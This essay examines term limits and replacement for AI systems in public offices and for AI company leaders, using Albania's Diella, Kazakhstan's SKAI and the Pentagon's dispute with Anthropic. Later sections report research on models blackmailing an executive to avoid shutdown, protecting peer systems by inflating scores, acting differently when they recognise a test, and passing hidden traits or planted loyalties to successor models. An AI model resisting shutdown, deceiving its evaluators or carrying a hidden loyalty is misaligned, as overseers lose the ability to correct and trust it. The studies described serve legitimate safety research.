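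Better surveillance might also change which leaders try to stay past their term limits. A president who could read everyone's messages would be less likely to misjudge his popularity. He might leave quietly if he saw that he would fail, but if he saw that he could win, he would have a list of people to arrest. Failed attempts would then become rarer without term limits being any safer.

These are predictions, and most of Rozenshtein's scenarios require the courts to give presidents a great deal of freedom. Opponents can also use AI to organise, check official claims or uncover fraud. A leader's advantage comes from having better systems than everyone else, or from controlling the networks and police records that make surveillance possible.

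The change might also be too gradual for anyone to protest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Rose Hadshar describes a future United States in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Behind the scenes, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Presidents could come and go on schedule, much as consuls did under the Roman emperors. The world is still far from this. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

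### Whether a ruler's goals could last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could entrench power for far longer than the ten years a former president might keep control. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and argue that it would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't predict that anyone will build such an institution. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar case in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, and thinks mechanisms for this kind of lock-in are fairly likely to arrive within our lifetimes.

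The argument has four premises:

1. People can store a detailed set of goals without losing any of it.
2. They can build AI systems that pursue those goals.
3. The systems will keep pursuing them as they learn and meet new situations.
4. No rival or disaster will destroy the institution.

Storage is the easiest part. Writing preserves what people said but not what they would have said about something new, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. A stored AI system that had spent years questioning an institution's founders could answer such questions, and computers can copy it exactly. If each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of damage to a given digit, taking the majority of three copies gives the wrong digit about three times in 10,000, and taking the majority of five gives it about once in 100,000. This works only if the damage to each copy is independent,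 so the copies must be far apart.

Perfect storage doesn't settle disputes about what the founders meant. MacAskill compares an AI-enforced constitution to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to decide cases in place of the Supreme Court. But in 1791 Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether the Constitution, which both had helped write, allowed Congress to charter a national bank. Madison opposed the first bank but signed the charter of the second as president in 1816. A copy of Madison from 1787 might reject what Madison later learned.

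The dispute is a bigger problem for founders who want their wishes carried out than for people who fear lock-in. An institution that always follows the 1787 copy has a final answer to every question, and nobody alive can change that answer, even if it is bad.

Pursuing the stored goals requires a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody had solved it when they wrote. They add that failing to solve it might not bring back ordinary politics, because powerful AI systems with unintended goals could take control themselves. A ruler who tried to make his wishes permanent could therefore lose power to the AI systems meant to carry them out. Forethought says a coup that relied on such systems might succeed at first and last until they seized power for themselves.

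*AGI and Lock-in* expresses less confidence in the third premise than in storage, because the goals of systems that keep learning may gradually change. Its main remedy is to keep a copy of the original system that has learned nothing since the institution was founded. For a hard case, the institution would start this copy, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for a decision. It could also brief several copies in different ways and take a majority vote. MacAskill would use the original to check that later systems still follow the constitution.

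Votes among copies remove random mistakes but not shared ones. If each of nine copies has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, and the mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about once in 1,100 cases. If all nine always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong once in ten. Copies of one system seem especially likely to share their mistakes. The original would also have no information about the modern world beyond its briefing, so whoever wrote the briefing could influence the decision, as can happen in a citizens' assembly.

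An institution could avoid some of these problems by banning philosophical questions that might change its systems' values, or by halting technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues mention both options, and they are most confident of million-year stability on Earth partly because a society could survive there without changing. But a society that stopped inventing could lose to a rival that kept developing new technology.

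The last premise depends on whether the institution has rivals, because invasion has ended many regimes that expected to last. Hitler's Reich was meant to last a thousand years and lasted 12. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with overwhelming economic and military power over everybody else, which could therefore watch any potential rival. A reader of MacAskill's post asks what would happen if there were several such institutions with conflicting values. Natural selection might then determine which values survived, and the founders' choices would matter much less. MacAskill suggests that each power could keep whatever it started with, because defence may become permanently easier than attack, especially between star systems, but this is a guess about weapons that don't exist.

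Leaving aside alien civilisations, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. Far less stability would be enough to undermine rotation. An institution that nobody could change for 60 years would last through 15 four-year terms, and few of the objections rule that out.

### The end of death as a limit on rule

Many rulers lost power only when they died, because nothing else could remove them. Hoover, for example, led the FBI until his death. If medicine could stop ageing, as Finnveden and colleagues think possible, old age would no longer limit how long someone could hold power.

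Aging may have mattered less as a limit on dictators' rule than people assume. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, because most lose power in some other way first. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

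But the four-year figure applies to a world in which rulers still face coups and revolts. In an invented example, a ruler has a 10 per cent chance each year of being overthrown and a 2 per cent chance of dying. He would rule for about eight years on average, or ten if he could not die. If loyal AI cut his yearly chance of being overthrown to 0.5 per cent, he would rule for 40 years on average, or 200 if he could not die. Ending death would therefore matter most after AI had made overthrow unlikely.

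A ruler might keep power even after death, because AI systems could continue to follow his wishes. MacAskill also expects people to be able to choose the preferences of the beings they create, and he thinks most new minds would probably be AI systems designed by people. A ruler could then obey a term limit by handing power to a series of successors designed to want what he wants, so that the office would keep changing hands with a carry-over of 1.

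### Which leaders are most likely to try

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent.

The 23 per cent figure applies only if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and developers solve the alignment problem. Someone who thought superintelligence 80 per cent likely, and a solution to alignment 50 per cent likely if superintelligence arrived, would lower the figure to about 9 per cent. The risk that AI systems take control for themselves would be separate.

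| Route | Estimate in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| All routes together | about 23% |
| Routes that involve a head of government | more than half of the total |
| Routes through an AI company's leader | about 8% |

The two largest routes to entrenched power both involve heads of government. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders rank lower because governments can notice when a domestic company is gaining too much power and step in, while a head of government already commands the army and the police.

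The estimates have wide ranges and combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, so the order of the routes is more useful than the percentages. Even the order depends on whether governments can see what companies are doing. If ministries and armies depended on a company's systems, and those systems had secret loyalties, the government might notice too late. Forethought's study of coups treats this as a serious danger.

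Term limits can do little to prevent entrenched power in an autocracy, which probably has no working limit to strengthen. They are more relevant to an elected leader who relies on an AI company's systems to stay in power. In return, the company may want contracts or protection from regulation. If she left on schedule, her side of the bargain would end, but the company would remain and could offer her successor the same arrangement.

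### AI as an enforcer of term limits

An AI workforce that could keep a leader in power could also stop obeying her. If the systems that pay soldiers, publish decrees and pass on orders ignored a president's instructions once her last term ended, she could refuse to leave the palace, but nobody outside would receive her orders. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law. Rozenshtein lists this among possible remedies, though he notes that developers still have to work out what following the law means.

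A law-following AI system could enforce term limits more easily than most laws, because terms are easy to count. But most leaders who got around their limits had the law changed or reinterpreted first. Where the constitution had been amended, the system would have obeyed the new version. In Burundi, it would have had to accept the court's ruling that Pierre Nkurunziza could run again, or overrule the judges.

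Programmers could close this gap by making the term limit impossible to change, but that would be a form of lock-in. A milder rule would let legislators change the limit only for future presidents, as Ecuador did in 2015. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist all sources of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting. A system built on this principle would protect the next election and let voters choose the winner.

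The system should also be able to refuse orders but not arrest anyone. If it could remove a president, whoever controlled it would be more powerful than the president. A refusal at the wrong moment could also be dangerous, for instance if a country were under attack and two people claimed to be its lawful leader.

Presidents can veto laws that restrict their own use of AI, as Rozenshtein points out, and they can hide military systems behind official secrecy. He suggests that slow, independent-minded officials may protect against tyranny, even though they frustrate presidents. A country could therefore keep people in the jobs that a leader would most depend on to stay in office, such as running elections and commanding soldiers in the capital, even after AI could do the work more cheaply. According to Qureshi's summary of the interview, Hadshar also wants several branches of government to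 have the best AI systems, so that legislators and judges could check how the executive was using its own.

### What a handover would have to include

When a harbour master leaves, the city usually collects his keys and changes the name on the door. An office that runs on AI would need a more thorough handover. Forethought recommends most of the measures below as permanent safeguards, and a change of leader would be a natural time to apply them.

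| Measure | What it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New passwords and permissions | Orders from the former leader | Leaves loyalties already in the system |
| Outside audit of the model, its training data and its code | Secret loyalties | Auditors may lack access or good enough tools |
| Comparing the model with a digital fingerprint taken after training | Later tampering | Misses anything that was there from the start |
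| Several independent suppliers | Control by one company | Suppliers may all build on the same model |
| Dividing command of military AI among several people | One person seizing control | They may act together |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from all the numbers that make up a model, so any change to the model changes the code. Several institutions would have to keep copies of the original code so that nobody could replace both the model and the record.

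Even imperfect audits can help. An audit that finds and removes 44 per cent of captured systems at each handover lowers carry-over from 0.9 to about 0.5. With four-year terms and λ at 0.1, this reduces the captured share from 79 to 38 per cent. The calculation assumes that auditors miss systems at random. If they always miss the best-hidden ones, those systems will survive every later audit too.

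Using several suppliers helps only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose each of three suppliers has a one in five chance of supplying a system with a secret loyalty, and the office acts only when at least two systems agree. If the risks are independent, two or more systems will have secret loyalties about 10 per cent of the time, and they could work together only if they were loyal to the same person. If all three suppliers built on the same model, the chance could be 20 per cent, no better than with one supplier. Forethought makes the same point about military systems and recommends that different AI projects supply the models behind them.

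A leader who intends to stay could cancel audits or appoint friendly auditors before the handover. Forethought replies that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. It also expects many leaders to try to seize power only if they see an easy opportunity. Safeguards might deter these leaders even if a more determined one could remove the safeguards.

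An incoming president has strong reason to search for AI systems that still serve her predecessor, but much less reason to give up an AI workforce that will obey her just as reliably once it is reset. Courts and legislators therefore need to help set the terms of the handover, ideally before anyone knows who the next president will be.

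## Replacing AI systems that hold decision roles

An incoming president can reset an AI system that works for her, but some AI systems hold posts of their own. Albania has an AI minister, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has an AI program with a vote on its board, and the United Arab Emirates has given an AI system an advisory seat in its cabinet. A term limit for such a system makes sense only if the system itself makes the decisions, rather than a person directing it. The rule would also have to define what must change for the post to count as having a new holder.

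### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians obtain state documents. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would oversee public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). A week later, its avatar addressed parliament and described its role as helping people, not replacing them (Semini, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, 2025).

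The presidential decree that appointed Rama also made him directly responsible for Diella. The broadcaster DW found no evidence that the system made real decisions. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot" and that nobody outside government knew what data it used or who maintained it.

In November 2026 Rama presented a new centralised procurement system for Albania and said that work on it was about to start. People will still make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an account by the government's Media and Information Agency. But Diella's software would assemble a file on every bidding company from more than 40 public registers, and would supervise the technical specifications, price ceilings and evaluation of bids. If the plan works, Diella will move from having a minister's title without a minister's power to something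 like the position of a chief clerk who keeps the records that decision-makers rely on.

Giving a decision role to an AI system offers little protection against bribery if the people who configure the system can be bribed. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that a state agency, AKSHI, built Diella, Albania's AI minister, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reports that prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone by August, and that the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

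Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that Albania also plans a second procurement assistant, called Gjoni. If both assistants run on the same model and take instructions from the same officials, they will effectively be one system.

### Kazakhstan's voting director and the Emirates' adviser

SKAI has more formal power than Diella. Samruk-Kazyna, which manages Kazakhstan's main state companies, introduced SKAI as an independent member of its board in October 2025. Marabai reported in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) that SKAI could vote on strategic and financial matters. It still had a vote on the board in September 2026, according to *Inside Kazakhstan’s push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Dominican Republic Post.

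A single vote rarely decides the outcome of a board decision. On a hypothetical board with eight other directors, each of whom independently supports 90 per cent of proposals, the ninth vote would break a tie about once in 220 decisions. SKAI could have much more influence through the analysis it gives the other directors before they vote.

The government can also remove SKAI at any time. The Kazakh government, the fund's sole shareholder, appointed it (Ospanov, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors*), and the prime minister chaired its first board meeting (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*). Critics quoted by Fergana News called the appointment "a publicity stunt". Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm, had already given an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investments in 2014.

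Later events at the fund suggest that an AI director did not fix its governance. In November 2026 the anti-corruption service detained its chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of corruption, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*. On 1 December the government appointed a successor, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors and ordered a package of reforms within a month. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) also reports Tokayev's complaint that the fund writes its own procurement rules, makes the purchases and checks its own compliance. One extra director could hardly have corrected that arrangement, and the alleged offence may not have involved any decision that came before the board.

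SKAI also analyses the board's decisions since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). Those records cover more of the board's history than most directors remember, but they also reflect the habits of the boards that Tokayev now wants to reform.

The Emirates' system has the weakest formal role of the three. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Ministers and directors make the decisions, but they would all receive advice from one system, so a fault in it could affect the cabinet and dozens of boards at once.

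### Who really decides

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) proposes a test for who holds power when an AI system is used to make decisions. If the people who design or deploy the system effectively control it, they hold the power. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works too fast and on too large a scale for them to control, the system itself may hold power. By this test, Rama and his officials hold Diella's power, the Kazakh government holds SKAI's, and Emirati ministers have kept their own. A term limit on any of the three systems would therefore leave the real decision-makers in place.

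Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some advanced AI systems already act as centres of power because they screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and execute trades with very little human involvement. They don't claim that these systems are persons. Under Lazar's test, the power over loans might still belong to the bank, since it could presumably switch off its loan system tomorrow. But if nobody at the bank reviews individual loans, the applicant is in much the same position whether the power belongs to the bank or to the system.

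An AI system's title is a poor guide to whether it needs a term limit. A program with no title that decides 10,000 loans a month needs one more than an AI "minister" that answers questions about forms. A sensible rule would apply to kinds of decisions, such as approving loans or scoring bids, and would cover any system that makes them without meaningful human review.

### What would count as a new officeholder

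Albania has had a "Diella 2.0", and Tirana Times mentioned plans for a 3.0. A law that limited Diella to four years would be easy to satisfy if each new version counted as a new minister. Some presidents have reset their term counts by adopting a new constitution, and a supplier could reset Diella's by releasing a new version.

An AI office has at least four parts that somebody could replace.

| Replacement | What changes | What persists |
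|---|---|---|
| New version, same developer | The model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned | The developer's methods and interests, much of the training data, the operator |
| New developer | The company, its methods and its interests | The operator, the office's records, public text that all developers train on |
| New written specification | The rules the system should follow | The developer and operator, and any behaviour the new rules fail to reach |
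| New operator | Who gives instructions, supplies data and reads the results | The model, with its flaws and any hidden loyalty |

A new version from the same developer resembles a new official from the same family and school.

Replacing an AI system with one from a different developer can change policy without anyone having chosen the change. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, point out that two agents with the same goals and beliefs may act differently because one tolerates more risk. Suppose a system must choose between a certain gain of 3 and a coin toss that gains 10 or loses 1. The coin toss is worth 4.5 on average, but a sufficiently cautious system takes the 3. A system running a port might face this kind of choice when deciding whether to bring in a tanker before a storm.

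Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish AI agents that copy their user's attitude to risk from agents whose attitude the developer sets. In the port, agents that copied the harbour master would become bolder or more cautious when a new master arrived. If the developer set their attitude, it would change when the city changed supplier, and the council might not find out until the next storm.

Giving a model a new written specification is more like changing a law than replacing an official. Developers write specifications that describe how a model should behave and train the model to follow them, and an operator can add its own instructions. An office could use a new specification to forbid favours to one shipping company. But training might not remove everything the old rules encouraged, and whoever writes the specification has more lasting power than any version of the model.

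Replacing the operator of an AI system helps most when people have corrupted the office and the software is sound. If a court convicted the AKSHI officials, replacing them would do more for Albanian procurement than replacing the model they ran. If the fault lies in the model, replacing the model matters more, because even an honest new agency would go on using the faulty one.

A shared name can make it unclear which system has been replaced. At Samruk-Kazyna, SKAI is the name of both the director and a set of AI tools that includes a central data platform, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*. The government could dismiss the director but keep the platform that supplies the other directors' figures.

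The earlier model of captured terms roughly estimates how much each replacement achieves. Suppose half the captures of an AI office come from the operator, 25 per cent from the developer, 15 per cent from the specification and 10 per cent from a fault in one version. A replacement ends only the captures that come from the parts it changes, so carry-over is the share that comes from the parts it leaves unchanged. The last column again assumes four-year terms and one capture every ten years.

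| What the office replaces | Carry-over | Captured share |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 0.90 | 79% |
| Specification | 0.85 | 71% |
| Developer and version | 0.65 | 49% |
| Operator | 0.50 | 38% |
| Developer, version and operator | 0.15 | 22% |

The shares are invented, and another office might have a quite different mix. But the cheapest replacement, a software update, may also be the least useful. Research on AI models gives good reason to doubt the table's assumption that each new part is independent of the one it replaces.

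### Different companies, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar mistakes. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

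Suppose an office's old and new systems each misjudge 20 per cent of cases, with three possible wrong answers in each case. If their errors were independent and random, the new system would repeat about 7 per cent of the old one's mistakes. If both were wrong in 10 per cent of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those, the new system would repeat 30 per cent of the old one's mistakes. An applicant whom the old system wrongly rejected would then be over four times as likely to be wrongly rejected by the new one as they would be if the errors were independent.

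Replacement would still correct most of the old mistakes in this example, though it would also introduce new ones. Models can also share mistakes without sharing a loyalty. Two models may misread the same legal clause because they were trained on the same textbooks, but that wouldn't make either of them loyal to a former minister.

However, shared mistakes make replacements harder to check. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found that AI models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. An office that used its old AI system to choose the new one might therefore end up with the candidate most like the old one. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish how similar the newest models are.

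### How a trait can pass to a successor

A new model can also inherit a trait from an old one through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything besides numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose owls about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before this training.

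Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with a more worrying trait. They took a model that had become hostile after training on insecure code and had it generate numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a student model on the rest. The student gave harmful answers to about 10 per cent of ordinary open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

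The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, meaning the general-purpose models that developers start from before further training. The mathematics explains why a shared starting point matters. Let *d* be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the base model's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about *Jd*. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small training step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher changes its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

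*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²

which can never be negative. Whatever the training examples were about, the step can't take the student away from the teacher's change, and it usually takes the student towards it. A student with a different starting point has different weights, so the argument doesn't apply.

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced much of the effect to a small number of words or digits where teacher models with different traits would have made different choices. They also found that even paraphrasing the prompts could usually suppress it. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues adapted the technique into a deliberate attack that also worked across models, and filtering the data did not stop it.

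Developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones. If the outgoing berth program wrote practice cases for its successor, a preference for one shipping company could pass into the new program without any single case looking suspicious. Switching companies may not prevent this, since many companies build products on the same openly available base models. An office that wants an independent successor should therefore ask which base model the new program uses and which models produced its training data.

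### Whether AI systems resist replacement

Human officeholders often fight to stay in office. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether AI models would do something similar. It gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model had the goal of serving American interests and read that an executive with different aims would shut it down at 5 p.m. that day. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair.

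Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of test runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some models also resorted to blackmail when their replacement would have had the same goals. Direct instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail rarer but did not eliminate it.

Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. But developers knew the scenario well by then. Anthropic also found that training a model on situations very similar to the test improved its score but did little to improve its behaviour elsewhere, and that teaching it the reasons for good conduct generalised better.

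Models may also protect one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues had models assess or manage another AI system that faced shutdown if it performed badly. Some models inflated the other system's score or interfered with its shutdown, although nobody had asked them to protect it. An office that lets one AI system judge whether another should keep its post would need people to check that judgment.

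These experiments show that a model can behave this way and help researchers find out what triggers the behaviour, but they don't measure how often it would happen in workplaces. Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario so that the model had few other ways to avoid replacement, and a story with an affair, a deadline and an unguarded inbox makes blackmail an obvious next step. The researchers knew of no similar case in real use. A blackmail message also doesn't show whether the model has anything like a desire to survive, because it may be continuing a familiar plot.

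A test that finds no misbehaviour is also limited evidence of safety. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 runs, its true rate in that scenario could still be as high as 3 per cent, and its rate in a different scenario could be anything. Models may also recognise a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in about 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This gap suggests that an obviously artificial scenario could make a model look safer than it is, although a model's statements may not reflect what it believes.

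For now, people are more likely than software to obstruct a replacement. The supplier wants to keep its contract, staff don't want to learn a new system, and a minister may like the answers he gets from the old one.

### What the Pentagon learned about switching

In 2026 the US Department of Defense found that dropping an AI supplier can be hard. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

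The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Claude had been the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks, and staff had built it into their work through other companies' software. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in strikes on Iran within a day of the president's order. Rival developers were eager to take over, but a new model still needed security clearance, connections to classified data and users who knew its weaknesses.

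The case does not prove that switching always takes six months, because nobody had designed these systems for a quick change of supplier and the military was about to go to war.

The courts then reviewed the government's reasons for removing Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

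Each side had a reasonable fear. An army that depends on a model has given its developer some power over military operations. But a government that can expel any supplier it dislikes can pressure developers into removing safeguards, including those against illegal orders from a leader who wants to stay in power. A replacement date fixed years in advance would reduce that pressure, because it would apply to every supplier, whatever it had said or refused to do. It would also have given the Pentagon time to prepare.

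### Expiry dates for AI authority

An office could put an expiry date on a system's authority to decide without settling whether the software stays in use. Suppose a city lets a program assign berths until 31 December 2028. From then on, the program can still suggest berths, but a person must sign each assignment before it takes effect, unless the council has approved a successor.

The council would need to begin about a year earlier. The candidate replacement would first run alongside the current program without any authority. If the two systems disagreed on 80 of 1,000 assignments, harbour staff could study those cases and decide which system was right. They should also study a random sample of the cases where the systems agreed, since correlated models can make the same mistakes. The people who approve the replacement should not be the ones who operate it.

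An expiry date works only if the office can operate without the program. If nobody at the port remembers how to assign berths, the council will renew the old program every time, even if it is unhappy with it. The port could prevent this by running one day a month without the program. If ships queued for hours on those days, the council would know that the port had become dependent on the program, and it could train more staff before the deadline.

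Buying from several suppliers makes the deadline more believable, but a supplier that holds a contract and does no work is little help in an emergency. The port could give a second supplier a tenth of the berths to manage, so that its system stays connected and its staff know the harbour. Albania will face this problem on a larger scale if Diella becomes the only route to 40 registers. A second system could take over much sooner if the state owned the connections to those registers and published how they worked.

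A review could also examine the outgoing system's performance. Tokayev has ordered the government to assess Samruk-Kazyna's management board and the heads of its companies by 31 March 2027. The government could also assess SKAI by comparing its votes with the results of the projects it supported or opposed. If SKAI had always voted with the majority, the fund would learn that its independent director had added nothing to the vote.

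### The case for keeping a system that works

Frequent replacement has a disadvantage, because it exchanges a system with a track record for one without. If the old program has made 100,000 decisions without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors is probably below 0.003 per cent. A successor that has passed 1,000 trial cases could have a rate of up to 0.3 per cent, a hundred times higher, without anyone having reason to suspect it.

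A clean record is weaker evidence against capture. A program with a hidden loyalty might make 100,000 proper decisions and then favour its patron in the one that mattered. The record also covers only the conditions under which the system earned it, and those can change as outsiders learn how the system behaves. A shipping company that deals with the same program for years can work out which claims get it a good berth, so familiarity can lead to capture even if the program never learns anything about the company.

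Offices also can't always keep the system they have tested, because developers retire old models. Anthropic, for example, promises customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring one. An office that rents its AI from a developer will eventually have to replace it, perhaps at a bad moment, so it would do better to schedule the replacement itself.

How often to replace a system depends on the cost of each change. Suppose that capture strikes λ times a year, that every successor is independent, and that each replacement does as much harm as *K* years of capture, through new errors and disruption. With terms of *T* years, the average yearly harm, counted in captured years, is roughly

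λ*T*/2 + *K*/*T*

Longer terms increase the first quantity and reduce the second. Their sum is smallest when *T* = √(2*K*/λ). With one capture every ten years, a system should be replaced every two years if replacing it does as much harm as ten weeks of capture (*K* = 0.2), and every four years if it does as much harm as ten months of capture (*K* = 0.8). Better testing lowers *K*, so an office that tests its systems well can replace them more often.

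But the formula's recommendation is wrong if successors are not independent. At a carry-over of 1, the office pays *K* for each replacement and removes no capture. An office that can only get another version of the same model, run by the same agency, would probably do better to keep the tested system and spend the money on auditing it or on replacing the agency's managers.

Where independent successors exist, an office could stagger replacements. Three systems built on different base models could each handle every important case, with a person deciding whenever they disagreed. If the office replaced one system each year, each would serve for three years, and the newest would always work beside two that already had a track record in the role.

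## Rotation among those who run and audit AI companies

A city can replace the AI system in its harbour office every few years and still buy each one from the same company, run by the same person. The heads of AI companies have no term limits, so they stay until they resign or are dismissed. At some leading companies, the head controls the votes needed for a dismissal.

### Founders who can outvote everyone else

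In most listed companies, shareholders elect the board and the board can dismiss the chief executive. Dual-class companies weaken this check by giving some shares, usually the founders', more votes than others. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but controls 60 per cent of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). His special shares carry ten votes each. Meta's board could legally dismiss him, but he has enough votes to replace the board.

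SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI before listing its own shares in 2026, protects its head even more. Only holders of its Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he owns 93.6 per cent of those shares, according to *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that overseers of investment funds complained in a letter that he can lose his job only if he votes against himself. At other dual-class companies, boards usually keep formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. In 2024 Musk had said he wanted about a quarter of the votes at Tesla, his car company: "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned."

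A term limit for chief executives would not necessarily transfer voting control of a company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019, but together they kept just over half the shareholder votes.

Voting control doesn't always protect a founder, though. Adam Neumann controlled the office-rental company WeWork through special shares, but he resigned as chief executive in 2019 after its stock market listing collapsed and it urgently needed money. Investors have less power over an AI company with plenty of cash. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November 2026. But about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due within a year, so it may need investors again soon.

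### Why OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman

In 2023, a non-profit board, rather than a founder, controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, by majority vote. On 17 November, four of the six directors did so, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

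The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but needed other people to accept the decision. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, too many for the board to replace, signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's departure put the deal in doubt.

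Altman was therefore a little like Jefferson's king of Poland, whom parliament could remove any day but never did. His staff also openly supported him, and the directors never fully explained their decision in public. A later review found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about AI safety. A board with a clearer case and major investors already on its side might have succeeded.

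AI could help either side in such a dispute. If AI systems did most of OpenAI's research, a threat by employees to leave would matter less, and a board could more easily dismiss a popular chief executive. But if those systems followed his orders, the board's decision might have no effect. A board that wants to keep its power to dismiss the chief executive should therefore be able to cut off his access to the company's models at once, without asking anyone who reports to him.

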